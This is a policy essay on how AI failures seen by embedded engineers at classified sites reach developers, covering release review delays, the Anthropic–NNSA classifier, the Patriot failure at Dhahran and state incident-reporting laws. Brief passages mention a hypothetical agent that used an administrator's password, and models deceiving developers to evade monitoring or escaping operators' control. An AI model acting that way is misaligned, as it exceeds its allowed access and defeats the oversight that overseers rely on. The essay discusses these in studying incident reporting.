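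The engineer can still learn something by changing one detail at a time. If the error persists with new dates and a new source but disappears with a new factory name, it depends on the name, which is also the detail the agency least wants to release. The engineer could look for a public counterpart, such as a hotel that reopened last month but is still listed as closed on older web pages. This might demonstrate the general fault to the developer, but only someone inside the site can check how entrenched the model's error about the factory is, or whether a later model still makes it.

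In the closest documented case in AI, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, the NNSA then gave it a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a monitoring classifier. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from the agency's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back for checking.

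The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts concerned weapons, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. If there had been 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent could still raise none among 80. Anthropic did find false alarms when it tried the classifier on real traffic, which it called "more complex and surprising". News from the Middle East had prompted people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classed them as harmless.

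Anthropic says the classifier still worked well in practice, and it also caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But the company had an interest in presenting the project favourably. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She objects mainly to the need for the classifier. The method of passing information across the boundary seems to have worked, but the agency had set out to write something shareable and had a year of testing behind it. An engineer who comes across a fault unexpectedly has neither advantage. Anthropic could also look at real conversations to find what its invented prompts had missed, which a developer can't do on a classified network.

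### Harmless details that add up

A reviewer may approve each report on its own but still worry about what the reports reveal together. In the invented case, one report that mentions documents over 20,000 words reveals almost nothing. But if the engineer sends an updated count every month, the figures show how many long documents the office receives, and a sudden rise could reveal that it has a new source.

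The problem is much older than AI. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), written by a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quotes a 1959 US Atomic Energy Commission bulletin about shipping records. Staff could leave a single record unclassified because it covered such a small quantity, but enough records together revealed a total worth protecting. The bulletin's remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

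Quist agrees with that remedy and rejects the alternative of releasing every piece and then classifying the collection. An adversary who can get the pieces can put them together. Quist argues that if a collection reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake in leaving all the parts unclassified. He also argues that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either. This is less convincing, because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, when the worry is that a collection can reveal something no single item does.

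Classification experts disagreed in 1991 about whether a collection of unclassified information could itself be classified, but the current executive order and NASA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compilation* (2013), both go against Quist. Even under Quist's stricter approach, a collection could be classified if the compiler had added expert judgement. A developer's list of failures, sorted by cause and annotated by specialists, might well meet that condition.

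That list is a security risk because it probably sits on an ordinary company network and may include reports from several agencies. Each agency reviewed only its own reports, so no reviewer has seen the whole list. The developer can reduce the risk by leaving out the agency's name and giving the quarter instead of the date. The reviewer can keep a log of what has already gone out and decide in advance which detail will never leave the site. For the long reports, that detail would be the monthly count, which the developer can do without because it has the rate from the harbour test.

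### Why reviewers refuse, and how long they take

Reviewers probably lean towards refusal even when they have nothing against the developer, because releasing a secret is riskier for them than blocking a harmless report. Technical content makes this worse, since a reviewer who doesn't know what a model's standing instructions are will find it hard to say that releasing them is safe.

Several offices may also have to approve a report's release. The Department of Defense says that the time a public-release review takes depends partly on how many of its components have an interest in the material, and that some reviews involve offices outside the department. Each office can object, and few gain anything from release. If four offices each independently approved 80 per cent of reports, only 41 per cent would be approved by all four.

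Mistaken releases happen and are embarrassing. When the Pentagon gave The Intercept the disputed version of OpenAI's contract, an official promised to explain how staff had cleared the wrong document, then stopped answering questions. Reviewers who remember that episode are unlikely to become more willing to approve releases.

The best official figures on delay are for draft reports by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, rather than for failure reports. GAO asks the Defense Department to check these drafts within 30 days. Between May and November 2024, the department completed 33 sensitivity reviews, which look for controlled unclassified information, in an average of 54 days. Six security reviews, which look for classified information, took an average of 74 days. The department missed the deadline in 29 of the sensitivity reviews and four of the security reviews.

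The 74-day average for security reviews depends heavily on one of the six, which took 182 days. Without it, the average would have been about 52 days. In the previous six months, according to GAO, sensitivity reviews averaged 41 days and security reviews 44. But security reviews had been slower still in the half-year before that, so it is hard to see a steady trend in them. Sensitivity reviews were slower in the last period than in any of the earlier three.

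A one-page failure report should take less time to review than a long audit of nuclear forces, but GAO has a statute to support its deadlines and can complain to Congress, while an embedded engineer has neither advantage. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates for unofficial writing may be a closer guide to short documents. DIA's *PrePublication Review* gives up to 15 business days for an article or a set of slides, up to 20 for technical items such as data and charts, and 30 to 90 for manuscripts. These are only estimates, and the agency gives priority to official products.

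Delays like these matter because developers can replace a model within months. Suppose a security review takes 74 days, and preparing and transferring the report takes another 16. The developer hears about the missing "not" after three months. If it releases a new model every four months, its specialists may have nearly finished the next one by then. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three memoranda from January 2026 that call for adopting AI at wartime speed. If the department installs new models faster but doesn't speed up review, more of the reports will concern models it has already replaced.

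A late report can still be useful, partly because the old model may still be running on the classified network. The harbour test also stays useful longer than the description of the failure, because the developer can run it on every later model.

Engineers can probably shorten the wait by doing some of the reviewer's work. The Defense Department told GAO that it met the 30-day deadline whenever auditors had marked each part of a draft with its likely classification. GAO couldn't confirm this because it hadn't tracked it, but the claim is plausible. An engineer trained in derivative classification could mark each paragraph of a failure report and list the sources behind it. The customer and developer could also agree on a standard form before the first failure, so the reviewer has to examine only what is new in each report. Neither step would remove the wait for senior leaders to look at the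 draft, which the department considers the most important delay.

### Three ways to avoid releasing the report

A developer can build or rent an approved facility near its headquarters, where a team of cleared specialists reads the full record. In the invented case, the team could open the original 26,000-word report, see the paragraph marks and standing instructions, and perhaps find the cause in an afternoon.

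This is the most expensive option. The company needs people who understand its models and can get clearances, and the wait for clearances is hard to plan for. GAO cites a 2023 inspector general's review, which found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not accurately record how long their clearances took. GAO also found that the government lacked reliable data on how far agencies accept each other's clearances, so a team cleared for one customer might have to wait again for the next.

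A cleared team typically fails because its knowledge stays among cleared people. It may know exactly why the factory summary was wrong but be unable to explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model. This may not matter for faults in settings or instructions, because the team can send a correction straight to the site. For faults in the model itself, somebody usually still has to write a releasable report.

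The customer can instead keep a set of test questions on site, run them on each new model and tell the developer only the scores. Nobody has to release a document, and the questions can be as secret as the real work. Most of the work falls on the customer, whose experts have to write the questions, agree on the right answers and keep both up to date. The Pentagon may not be well prepared for this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Pentagon lacks standardised, comprehensive tests of AI safety, especially for open-ended uses. Summarising an intelligence report is a very open-ended use.

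A score can show that something is wrong, but it seldom shows what. If a model gets 188 of 200 questions right and its successor gets 182, the difference could easily be chance. If it isn't, the developer still doesn't know whether the new model drops negatives or misreads dates. Separate scores for long documents and for negatives would help, but very narrow categories start to reveal the mission. Test sets also miss any failure their authors didn't think of.

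Other parts of the government could run such tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) mentions a presidential memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AI developers that support testing in classified environments and sharing information so that developers can voluntarily improve their products. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through a task force. This could give a developer an official source of failure reports besides its own engineers, but the evaluators are looking mainly for capabilities and risks that affect national security. They are unlikely to be interested in everyday failures, such as a bad summary written for a clerk.

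The easiest option is for engineers to leave the site with general lessons but no documents. An engineer could tell headquarters, for example, that the model needs more testing on long reports. This requires little beyond the engineer's time and a conversation with a security officer about what the engineer may say.

A lesson without an example is easy to ignore. The developer's specialists may test a few long documents, see nothing wrong and conclude that the engineer was mistaken. The lesson also tends to lose detail each time someone repeats it. "Drops negatives above 20,000 words" can become "struggles with long inputs", which the developer probably already knew.

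A developer can combine the two easier methods. The engineer passes on the cleared lesson that long summaries lose negatives, and the developer writes 100 harmless documents to test for it. The agency runs the test and returns the number of failures at each length, so the reviewer has only a few numbers to check. This would work well for the missing "not" but would not detect the factory error.

### What the 2025 Pentagon contracts allow

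The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contain some of what these methods need. The Pentagon's AI office announced a ceiling of $200 million for each award (CDAO, 2025). According to contract papers obtained by The Intercept, the information-sharing provision covers test datasets, mission briefings and the department's plans for adopting AI.

The companies, in turn, agreed to brief the department on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategies, and take part in exercises that predict the risks of coming models. The stated hope is "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which would be hard without some discussion of failures.

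None of this creates a channel for failure reports. The provision allows the department to share datasets, but it doesn't show that the department ever did, or that the questions in them came from real failures. A benchmark could consist entirely of tasks made up before anyone had used the model. The released wording also names no reviewer, sets no deadline and gives engineers no way to submit a failure for review. A company that receives a classified dataset still has to keep it from staff who aren't allowed to see it, and they may include most of the people who train its models.

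The companies' own briefings can't fill the gap. Khlaaf objects that a developer has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the dangers of its own products. A developer that can't observe its model in use on a classified network also has to base its briefing mostly on tests done elsewhere.

Anthropic's description of its agreement comes closer to failure reporting. The company expected to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback". An account of the missing "not" would easily count as operational feedback. But the phrase comes from a company announcement, which doesn't specify who would provide the feedback or how detailed it would be.

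The 2025 agreements were also for prototypes, and a later contract for classified use may have different terms. The disputed OpenAI draft lists testing and refinement on "national security problem sets" among the company's tasks, but the papers don't explain what the sets contain. If they contain real tasks that went badly, OpenAI may have the beginnings of a very good channel for failure reports. But they could equally contain general exam questions about foreign policy.

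According to OpenAI, the Department of War also plans a working group with leaders from AI developers and cloud providers. OpenAI expects to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security there. The group could agree on a standard failure report and a time limit for reviewing it, though OpenAI's description includes neither.

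## Getting the developer to act on what its staff know

Once a reviewer releases the report on the harbour test, the developer knows that its model reverses about 12 per cent of negatives when it summarises English documents of more than about 20,000 words, but no one is obliged to fix the fault. The specialists who read the report probably have a new model to finish and a long list of complaints from commercial customers, and they can't see the summary that alarmed the analyst.

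### From the report to a repair

A developer that ranks failures by the number of complaints will put the missing "not" near the bottom. A fault in a public chatbot can produce thousands of complaints in a day, whereas a classified site may need three months to release one report. The released report also leaves out most of what made the failure serious. Headquarters learns that the error could have misled a decision, but not that a patrol nearly went to the wrong port. The customer and the developer could agree beforehand on a severity scale of one to four. Someone who has read the full record would choose the grade, and a reviewer should be able to release a single digit fairly easily.

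The specialists also need to know whether other sites have the same problem. Searching by conditions, such as failures in documents of more than 20,000 words, works better than searching for similar wording, because the same fault may lead a hospital to complain about a wrong discharge summary and a law firm about a reversed clause. The search should include commercial customers' logs where contracts allow it, since a match there would let the developer study the fault in documents that its ordinary staff are allowed to read.

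The precautions that make a report releasable also make it harder to match with others. If reports carry a random number and no agency name, the developer's staff can't tell whether two similar ones came from two agencies or from two engineers in the same office. With the agencies' consent, one cleared employee could keep the key to the numbers in an approved facility and tell colleagues only whether two reports are independent.

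A specialist then has to reproduce the failure, and a few attempts are not enough. If the model reverses 12 per cent of negatives at random, a test with ten negatives has about a 28 per cent chance of showing no errors. With 50 negatives, the chance falls to about one in 600. A developer that tests too little may close the report on a real fault because it "could not reproduce" it. If hundreds of attempts produce no errors, the cause probably lies in software or settings that differ between the developer's copy and the customer's, since the same document did fail on the customer's system. A contractor may own that software, in which case the developer can diagnose the fault but has no authority to repair it, and someone has to keep the report open until the contractor acts.

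### Repairs on site and repairs to the model

With the customer's approval, an embedded engineer can usually change what surrounds the model, such as the standing instructions, the length at which software splits documents, the databases the model searches and the permissions of an agent's account. If splitting causes the missing "not", a new setting might fix the problem in an afternoon. For the agent that used an administrator's password, the engineer can remove the password from the configuration file, which closes that route even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

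Something the model learned in training is much harder to correct. If a model keeps writing that a reopened factory is closed, an instruction to trust the document over earlier knowledge may help, but the outdated fact stays in the model and may reappear when someone phrases a question differently. A model that rates tips in one dialect as less urgent will also usually need retraining, unless the agency stops using it to sort tips. The fix for a refusal depends on its cause. If a separate classifier blocks the request, whoever controls the classifier can adjust it. If the model itself learned to refuse, new instructions may work in some cases, and the developer has to train a new model for the rest.

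To tell whether an error comes from the model or the surrounding software, the engineer can give the model the same document with as little of that software as possible. An error that persists probably comes from the model. The engineer should report the result even if a local fix works, since other sites may have the same fault.

After retraining, the specialists have to check that the new model keeps negatives in general, not just in harbour reports, so they should keep some test documents out of the training data. They also need to rerun tests for other failures, since a model that handles negatives more carefully might also refuse more often. The most convincing test is for the agency to run the new model on site on the office's 50 long reports, which produced six errors in March. The agency would have to release only the number of errors, and if that is zero, the improvement is very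 unlikely to be luck.

A developer that has confirmed a fault should warn its customers before the repair is ready, because the old model may stay in use for months. The warning should include a safe way to work in the meantime, such as having a person check every negative in summaries of documents over 19,000 words. Headquarters should also tell the engineer what became of the report, since at least one Xerox technician stopped making suggestions after hearing nothing back.

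### How Palantir turned field work into a product

Palantir is a useful example because its main product grew out of work at customers' sites, some of them military. Field engineers built something for one customer, product teams made a general version, and other customers then received it. Ganesh describes this process from around 2013, when Palantir did not yet have the product its engineers were supposed to deploy, which was later called Foundry.

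The storage system that crashed over a blank date came from an internal project, Phoenix. Its designers had worked in isolation. They didn't understand the financial customers whose data it would hold, and they shared no responsibility for making it run on a customer's premises. Ganesh created Project Frontline, which rotated software engineers into field work. He says about 350 people passed through it, including some who later worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Engineers had to deliver a fix before they left a site, respond when it broke, and describe the problem in terms that could apply elsewhere. Their work was judged by what went into the product, and learning something interesting was not enough.

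The logistics organisation with four names for a buyer shows how a local fix could become a general one. By Ganesh's recollection, this organisation settled on "customers". Palantir could not give everyone that answer, because another organisation might prefer identification numbers. It instead generalised a way for each organisation to define its own things and actions once, so that connected systems could share the definitions. Palantir calls this an ontology, and it became part of Foundry. Later engineers could connect a new customer's data to Foundry without having to invent the underlying product. Ganesh attributes Foundry's usefulness across industries to tens of thousands of hours of such field work.

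An AI developer could treat some failures in the same way. An engineer might first add an instruction that "client" and "billing entity" mean the same company. The product team could then let every customer supply a glossary and write a test that the model follows it.

However, Ganesh was promoting this approach. He also cites a post by Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, who calls forward-deployed engineering a product strategy rather than a role. Some of his figures are uncertain too. According to the written version of the talk, the number and size of the storage windows account for only 11.5 of the 14 terabytes he remembers, though this does not affect his argument. ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering as Product Strategy for AI Platform Development* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the talk, also objects that the examples come mainly from Palantir's successes. We cannot tell how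 often the process worked without knowing how many field solutions the product teams ignored.

A bigger difficulty is that Ganesh's examples concern missing features and broken software, which customers were eager to have fixed. The file viewer his team built overnight allowed a change of format that, as he tentatively recalls, cut a data job from 17 hours to about two. A wrong translation doesn't stop anyone's work, and a developer can't easily sell its repair as a new feature. Palantir's experience is therefore decent evidence that knowledge from sensitive sites can reshape a product when both customer and developer gain from it, but weak evidence that reports of quiet safety failures would receive the same attention. Judging engineers by what they ship could even discourage such reports, because an engineer who finds a fault that needs retraining has no fix of their own to ship.

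### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A developer can learn of a failure and fix it, but still be too late. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. An Army Patriot missile battery used to shoot down Scuds had failed to track the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a software fault that the Army had known about for two weeks.

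When the Patriot's radar detected something that resembled a Scud, its computer calculated a "range gate", the area of sky where the radar should look next. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The computer's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, and the software had to convert this count into a number with decimals. The registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little precision.

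The error grew by roughly a millionth of a second for every second the system stayed on. Over a long enough run this mattered, because a Scud travels a long way in a fraction of a second.

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
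| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Once a battery had been running for about 20 hours, the target was outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong place and the battery never fired at the Scud.

The fault had mattered much less in the Patriot's intended use. Engineers designed the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, which flew at up to about Mach 2, and expected it to operate for only a few hours before moving. The error was larger in the Gulf because batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5.

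The Army's Patriot Project Office, in Huntsville, Alabama, modified the software six times during the conflict as it learned about Scuds. It relied on what users told it and on other intelligence, because it had little recorded data from US units. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to use portable ones because they feared the devices could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders on the Patriots they controlled, and shared the data with the Army.

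On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they believed the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working. A 20 per cent shift after eight hours implies a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours, and the Patriot could not track a Scud beyond that point.

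On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was too long, because officials thought nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

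The users could have corrected the error themselves by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A battery that had run for a little over 100 hours by 25 February must have started on about 21 February, the day of the warning. A message giving an eight-hour limit might therefore have reached the crew before their radar became useless. The battery might still have missed the Scud, but it would have had a chance to fire at it.

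GAO's evidence is strong because its staff examined the software instructions, repeated the key calculations and discussed the facts with the officials involved, who generally agreed with them. The case is older than modern AI, and the Army was free to receive data from an ally, while many AI developers can't expect the same from a classified customer. But a developer could easily make the same error in judgement. If it learns that long documents cause a failure, it may assume that its other customers mostly use short ones. An embedded engineer could correct this assumption by asking one question in the office, and the answer may be much easier to release than a full failure report.

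### When the law treats the employee's knowledge as the company's

US crews knew how long they ran their batteries, but the project office did not. US law tries to prevent a similar gap in the medical device industry. Manufacturers of pacemakers, artificial joints and other devices often send representatives into operating rooms to advise surgeons on the equipment. Like embedded engineers, these representatives see the product in use, depend on the customer's goodwill and come across private information.

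Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does. This applies to events with the ordinary 30-day deadline and to those for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, has requested faster reports. Suppose a surgical stapler jams during an operation, and the surgeon finishes safely with another one. If the manufacturer's representative realises that the same malfunction would be likely to cause a serious injury if it happened again, the reporting period starts that day. The trade publication MD+DI explains that the period starts even if the regulatory department has not yet heard about the event, so companies have to train all their staff to recognise such events and report them internally without delay.

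The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction of this kind. The deadline is five working days when the FDA has asked for faster reports, or when the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. In the second case, whether the company has learned this depends on what certain employees know, such as managers of technical staff.

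A manufacturer also can't defend itself by choosing not to ask questions. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2026), the relevant section in the government's online edition of the rules, the information may come "from any source". The manufacturer must investigate each event, and the FDA treats anything the manufacturer could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device as reasonably known to it. If a report is incomplete, the manufacturer must explain why and describe how it tried to find the missing facts.

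The rule covers the manufacturer's own employees, but some representatives work for independent distributors. Under the general provisions of Part 803 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), distributors must keep records of incidents but do not have to report them. If AI law copied this rule, a consultant from Accenture who sees a model fail would be in a similar position.

The duty has not made reporting reliable. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Physician's Weekly breaks these down into 13,587 reports of deaths, about 1.55 million of injuries and 2.87 million of malfunctions, from 3,028 manufacturers. The companies filed 71.0 per cent within 30 days. They filed 9.1 per cent, about 400,000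 reports, more than 180 days after learning of the event, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025).

Some of the remaining reports may have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) quotes the study as saying only that companies had "not demonstrably" filed nearly a third within the deadline. Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, so a few companies' internal procedures may explain much of the problem. The study does not show whether representatives were slow to call headquarters or headquarters was slow to file.

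The study also cannot count events that nobody reported, so its figures measure only part of under-reporting. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers argued in an accompanying editorial that regulators also need to collect data from routine care. The device industry has had a legal deadline, a federal regulator and the "any employee" rule, but its critics still don't think waiting for reports is enough.

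If the same rule applied to classified AI work, the law would treat the developer as aware of a failure as soon as one cleared engineer saw it, even if nobody else at the company could lawfully hear about it. The developer might then have to send the regulator a report that it could not write. The law would have to provide for a cleared official to receive the engineer's account directly and, preferably, to decide what the developer's specialists may know.

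### What the AI incident laws would reach

California already requires developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents, and New York will soon do the same. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

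New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but a shorter ordinary deadline. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident, from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has.

Neither law contains the device rule's "any employee" wording. A developer in California could argue that it discovers an incident only when its safety team does. This argument might fail, because courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn while doing their jobs. The argument is weaker under New York's wording, because the deadline can start before anyone has concluded that an incident occurred. If an embedded engineer has seen facts that clearly point to an incident, a court could reasonably find that the developer has learned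 them.

The definition of an incident is a much greater obstacle. Both laws cover loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if death or injury results. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a model omits a "not" when translating an order, and people acting on the order send a convoy into a minefield, killing 60. The death toll would be high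 enough, but the mistranslation probably wouldn't count as any of these behaviours. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the same high threshold in the part of the law that protects employees. Most of what an embedded AI engineer sees would fall outside both state laws, whereas the device rules can require a report even when a stapler jams without hurting anyone.

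The laws might not cover even deception on a classified network. They cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring, but Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov after deployment, so a model that fooled only the department's monitoring might not qualify. The same behaviour could qualify in OpenAI's classified cloud, if OpenAI runs the safety stack there, as it says it does. The laws may therefore require less reporting from a developer when it has less view of how its model is behaving.

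Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a model to plan a lawful airstrike that killed more than 50 people, the strike would not count as a reportable catastrophe. Military work is not completely exempt, though, because loss of control that causes an injury is a separate kind of incident, and its definition doesn't mention catastrophic risk. If an AI agent escaped its operators' control at a military base and injured a soldier, the developer might still have to report it.

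California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could remove the duty to report. If the developer supplies its model through another company, as Anthropic did, the relevant contract may be with that company, and the exception might not apply. New York's law has no such exception. Federal secrecy law would still apply, but the developer could ask the agency whether it may at least file the date and a plain description of what the model did.

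These laws could apply even when the developer or the incident is outside California and New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that California's act does not expressly limit its scope to developers based there. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could therefore have a duty to report an incident at a base in Virginia if it sells the same model to New York businesses.

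Outsiders will learn little from these reports. Both states exempt them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions California shares with its legislature and governor may have trade secrets removed. California's yearly summaries start in January 2027, and New York's start a year later. The summaries will contain anonymised totals, so they are unlikely to show whether an embedded engineer was the first to notice an incident.

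A less prominent provision of California's law may do more for failure reports. It requires large developers to give employees who manage the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. Developers must also send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. The provision may not cover embedded engineers, and many failures are too minor to qualify, but a developer could easily send the same updates for every released report.

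A customer could go further by putting the device rule into its contract. Anything a user tells an embedded engineer would count as notice to the developer, which would have to reply within, say, ten working days. On classified work, the engineer or another cleared employee would have to send the reply, at least until a reviewer had released the report. The developer might respond by encouraging its engineers to ask fewer questions, so the contract should also specify how many of the model's answers the engineers check each month.

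## Estimating how much gets through and comparing it with telemetry

There appears to be no public data on what share of AI failures reaches a developer through its embedded staff. A contract that set the number of answers engineers check each month would begin to produce such data. Until then, a rough estimate can show which steps lose the most failures and whether sending more engineers would help. The inputs below are assumptions, which readers who know a particular site can replace with their own figures.

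### An estimate for embedded staff

Suppose embedded staff watch 2 per cent of a model's use. They recognise half of the failures they see and record half of those. Reviewers release 40 per cent of the records, and 70 per cent of the released reports reach the team that can fix the fault. Each percentage applies only to what survived the step before, so the chance that a single failure arrives is their product:

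p = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0014

Out of 10,000 failures, 9,800 happen when no engineer is watching. The engineers notice 100 of the other 200 and record 50 of those. Reviewers release 20 of the 50 records, and 14 reach the right team, which is 0.14 per cent of all the failures.

A developer needs only one good report to learn that a type of failure exists, so much depends on how often the failure recurs. If each occurrence has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that all n occurrences are lost is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore:

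P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P is about 75 per cent for a failure that occurs 1,000 times and about 1.4 per cent for one that occurs 10 times. In the hypothetical case of the missing "not", one office saw six errors in March. At that rate it would see 72 in a year, and the right team would have about a 10 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of them.

Independence is a poor assumption for release. A reviewer who decides that a description of the failure would reveal too much will probably refuse the next description for the same reason. Suppose the reviewer makes one decision for the whole failure type, with the same 40 per cent chance of approval, r. The other four steps still apply to each occurrence separately, and their combined chance is q = p / r = 0.0035. The chance that at least one occurrence passes those four steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the release decision multiplies it:

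P = r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

A failure that occurs 1,000 times now has about a 39 per cent chance of reaching the right team. The chance cannot exceed 40 per cent, because one refusal blocks the report however often the failure is seen. For a failure that occurs 10 times, the change makes almost no difference because so few records reach the reviewer.

| Assumptions | 10 occurrences | 1,000 occurrences, separate release decisions | 1,000 occurrences, one release decision |
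|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.4% | 75% | 39% |
| Staff watch 4% of use | 2.8% | 94% | 40% |
| Reviewers release 80% of records | 2.8% | 94% | 78% |
| Staff watch 0.2% of use | 0.14% | 13% | 12% |
| Staff recognise 5% of failures | 0.14% | 13% | 12% |

If reviewers judge each record separately, doubling the number of engineers helps as much as doubling the release rate. If they make one decision for all records of a failure, doubling the engineers raises the chance that the developer hears about a common failure from 39 to 40 per cent, while doubling the release rate raises it to 78 per cent. A developer that already hears about few common failures would probably gain more from agreeing a standard report with the reviewers than from hiring more engineers. Neither change makes the developer much more likely to hear about a failure that happens 10 times.

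Recognition can be all-or-nothing in the same way. If nobody on site reads the original language of a message, staff will miss every translation error, however many there are. If staff recognise half of all failure types every time and never recognise the rest, the ceiling for common failures falls to 20 per cent.

The estimate may also be too low, because users can bring failures to the engineer. The nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson observed passed on about 7 per cent of the problems that disrupted their work. If users notice half of a model's failures and mention 7 per cent of those to an engineer, and the later steps stay the same, this adds another 0.49 per cent. That is more than three times what the engineers find by watching, which suggests that being easy to approach may matter more than seeing many screens. Being easy to approach doesn't help with failures that users don't notice.

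### How much use 2 per cent would be

The US military's GenAI.mil platform gives an idea of how many people can use a single deployment. It opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million users in April, and the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), counted over 1.6 million in June. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it by September. An official estimated that about 500,000 of them used it almost every day.

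*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a larger figure in its headline that month. This contradicts the total of 1.7 million, since weekly users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* attributes a similar claim, "up to 2 million people a week", to the department's AI chief. The 1.7 million total fits the earlier counts better, and the 2 million figure may count something else, such as logins.

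Barron's estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800 forward-deployed engineers in November. Even if all of them worked on GenAI.mil, there would be one for every 625 heavy users. Anthropic's engineers would have no use of Claude to observe there, because the company's dispute with the department kept Claude off the platform. Even if each of the 800 could observe five people at once, they would cover 0.8 per cent of the heavy users, and at that rate reaching 2 per cent would take 2,000 engineers.

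Engineers can review far more prompts by reading logs than by watching users work. CDAO says users generated "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. If the total was 50 million, 16 people working full-time for six months could spend a minute on each of a million prompts, or 2 per cent. A minute is long enough to spot a refusal but seldom long enough to check a translation or a budget figure. At five minutes per prompt, reviewing the same million in six months would take about 80 people.

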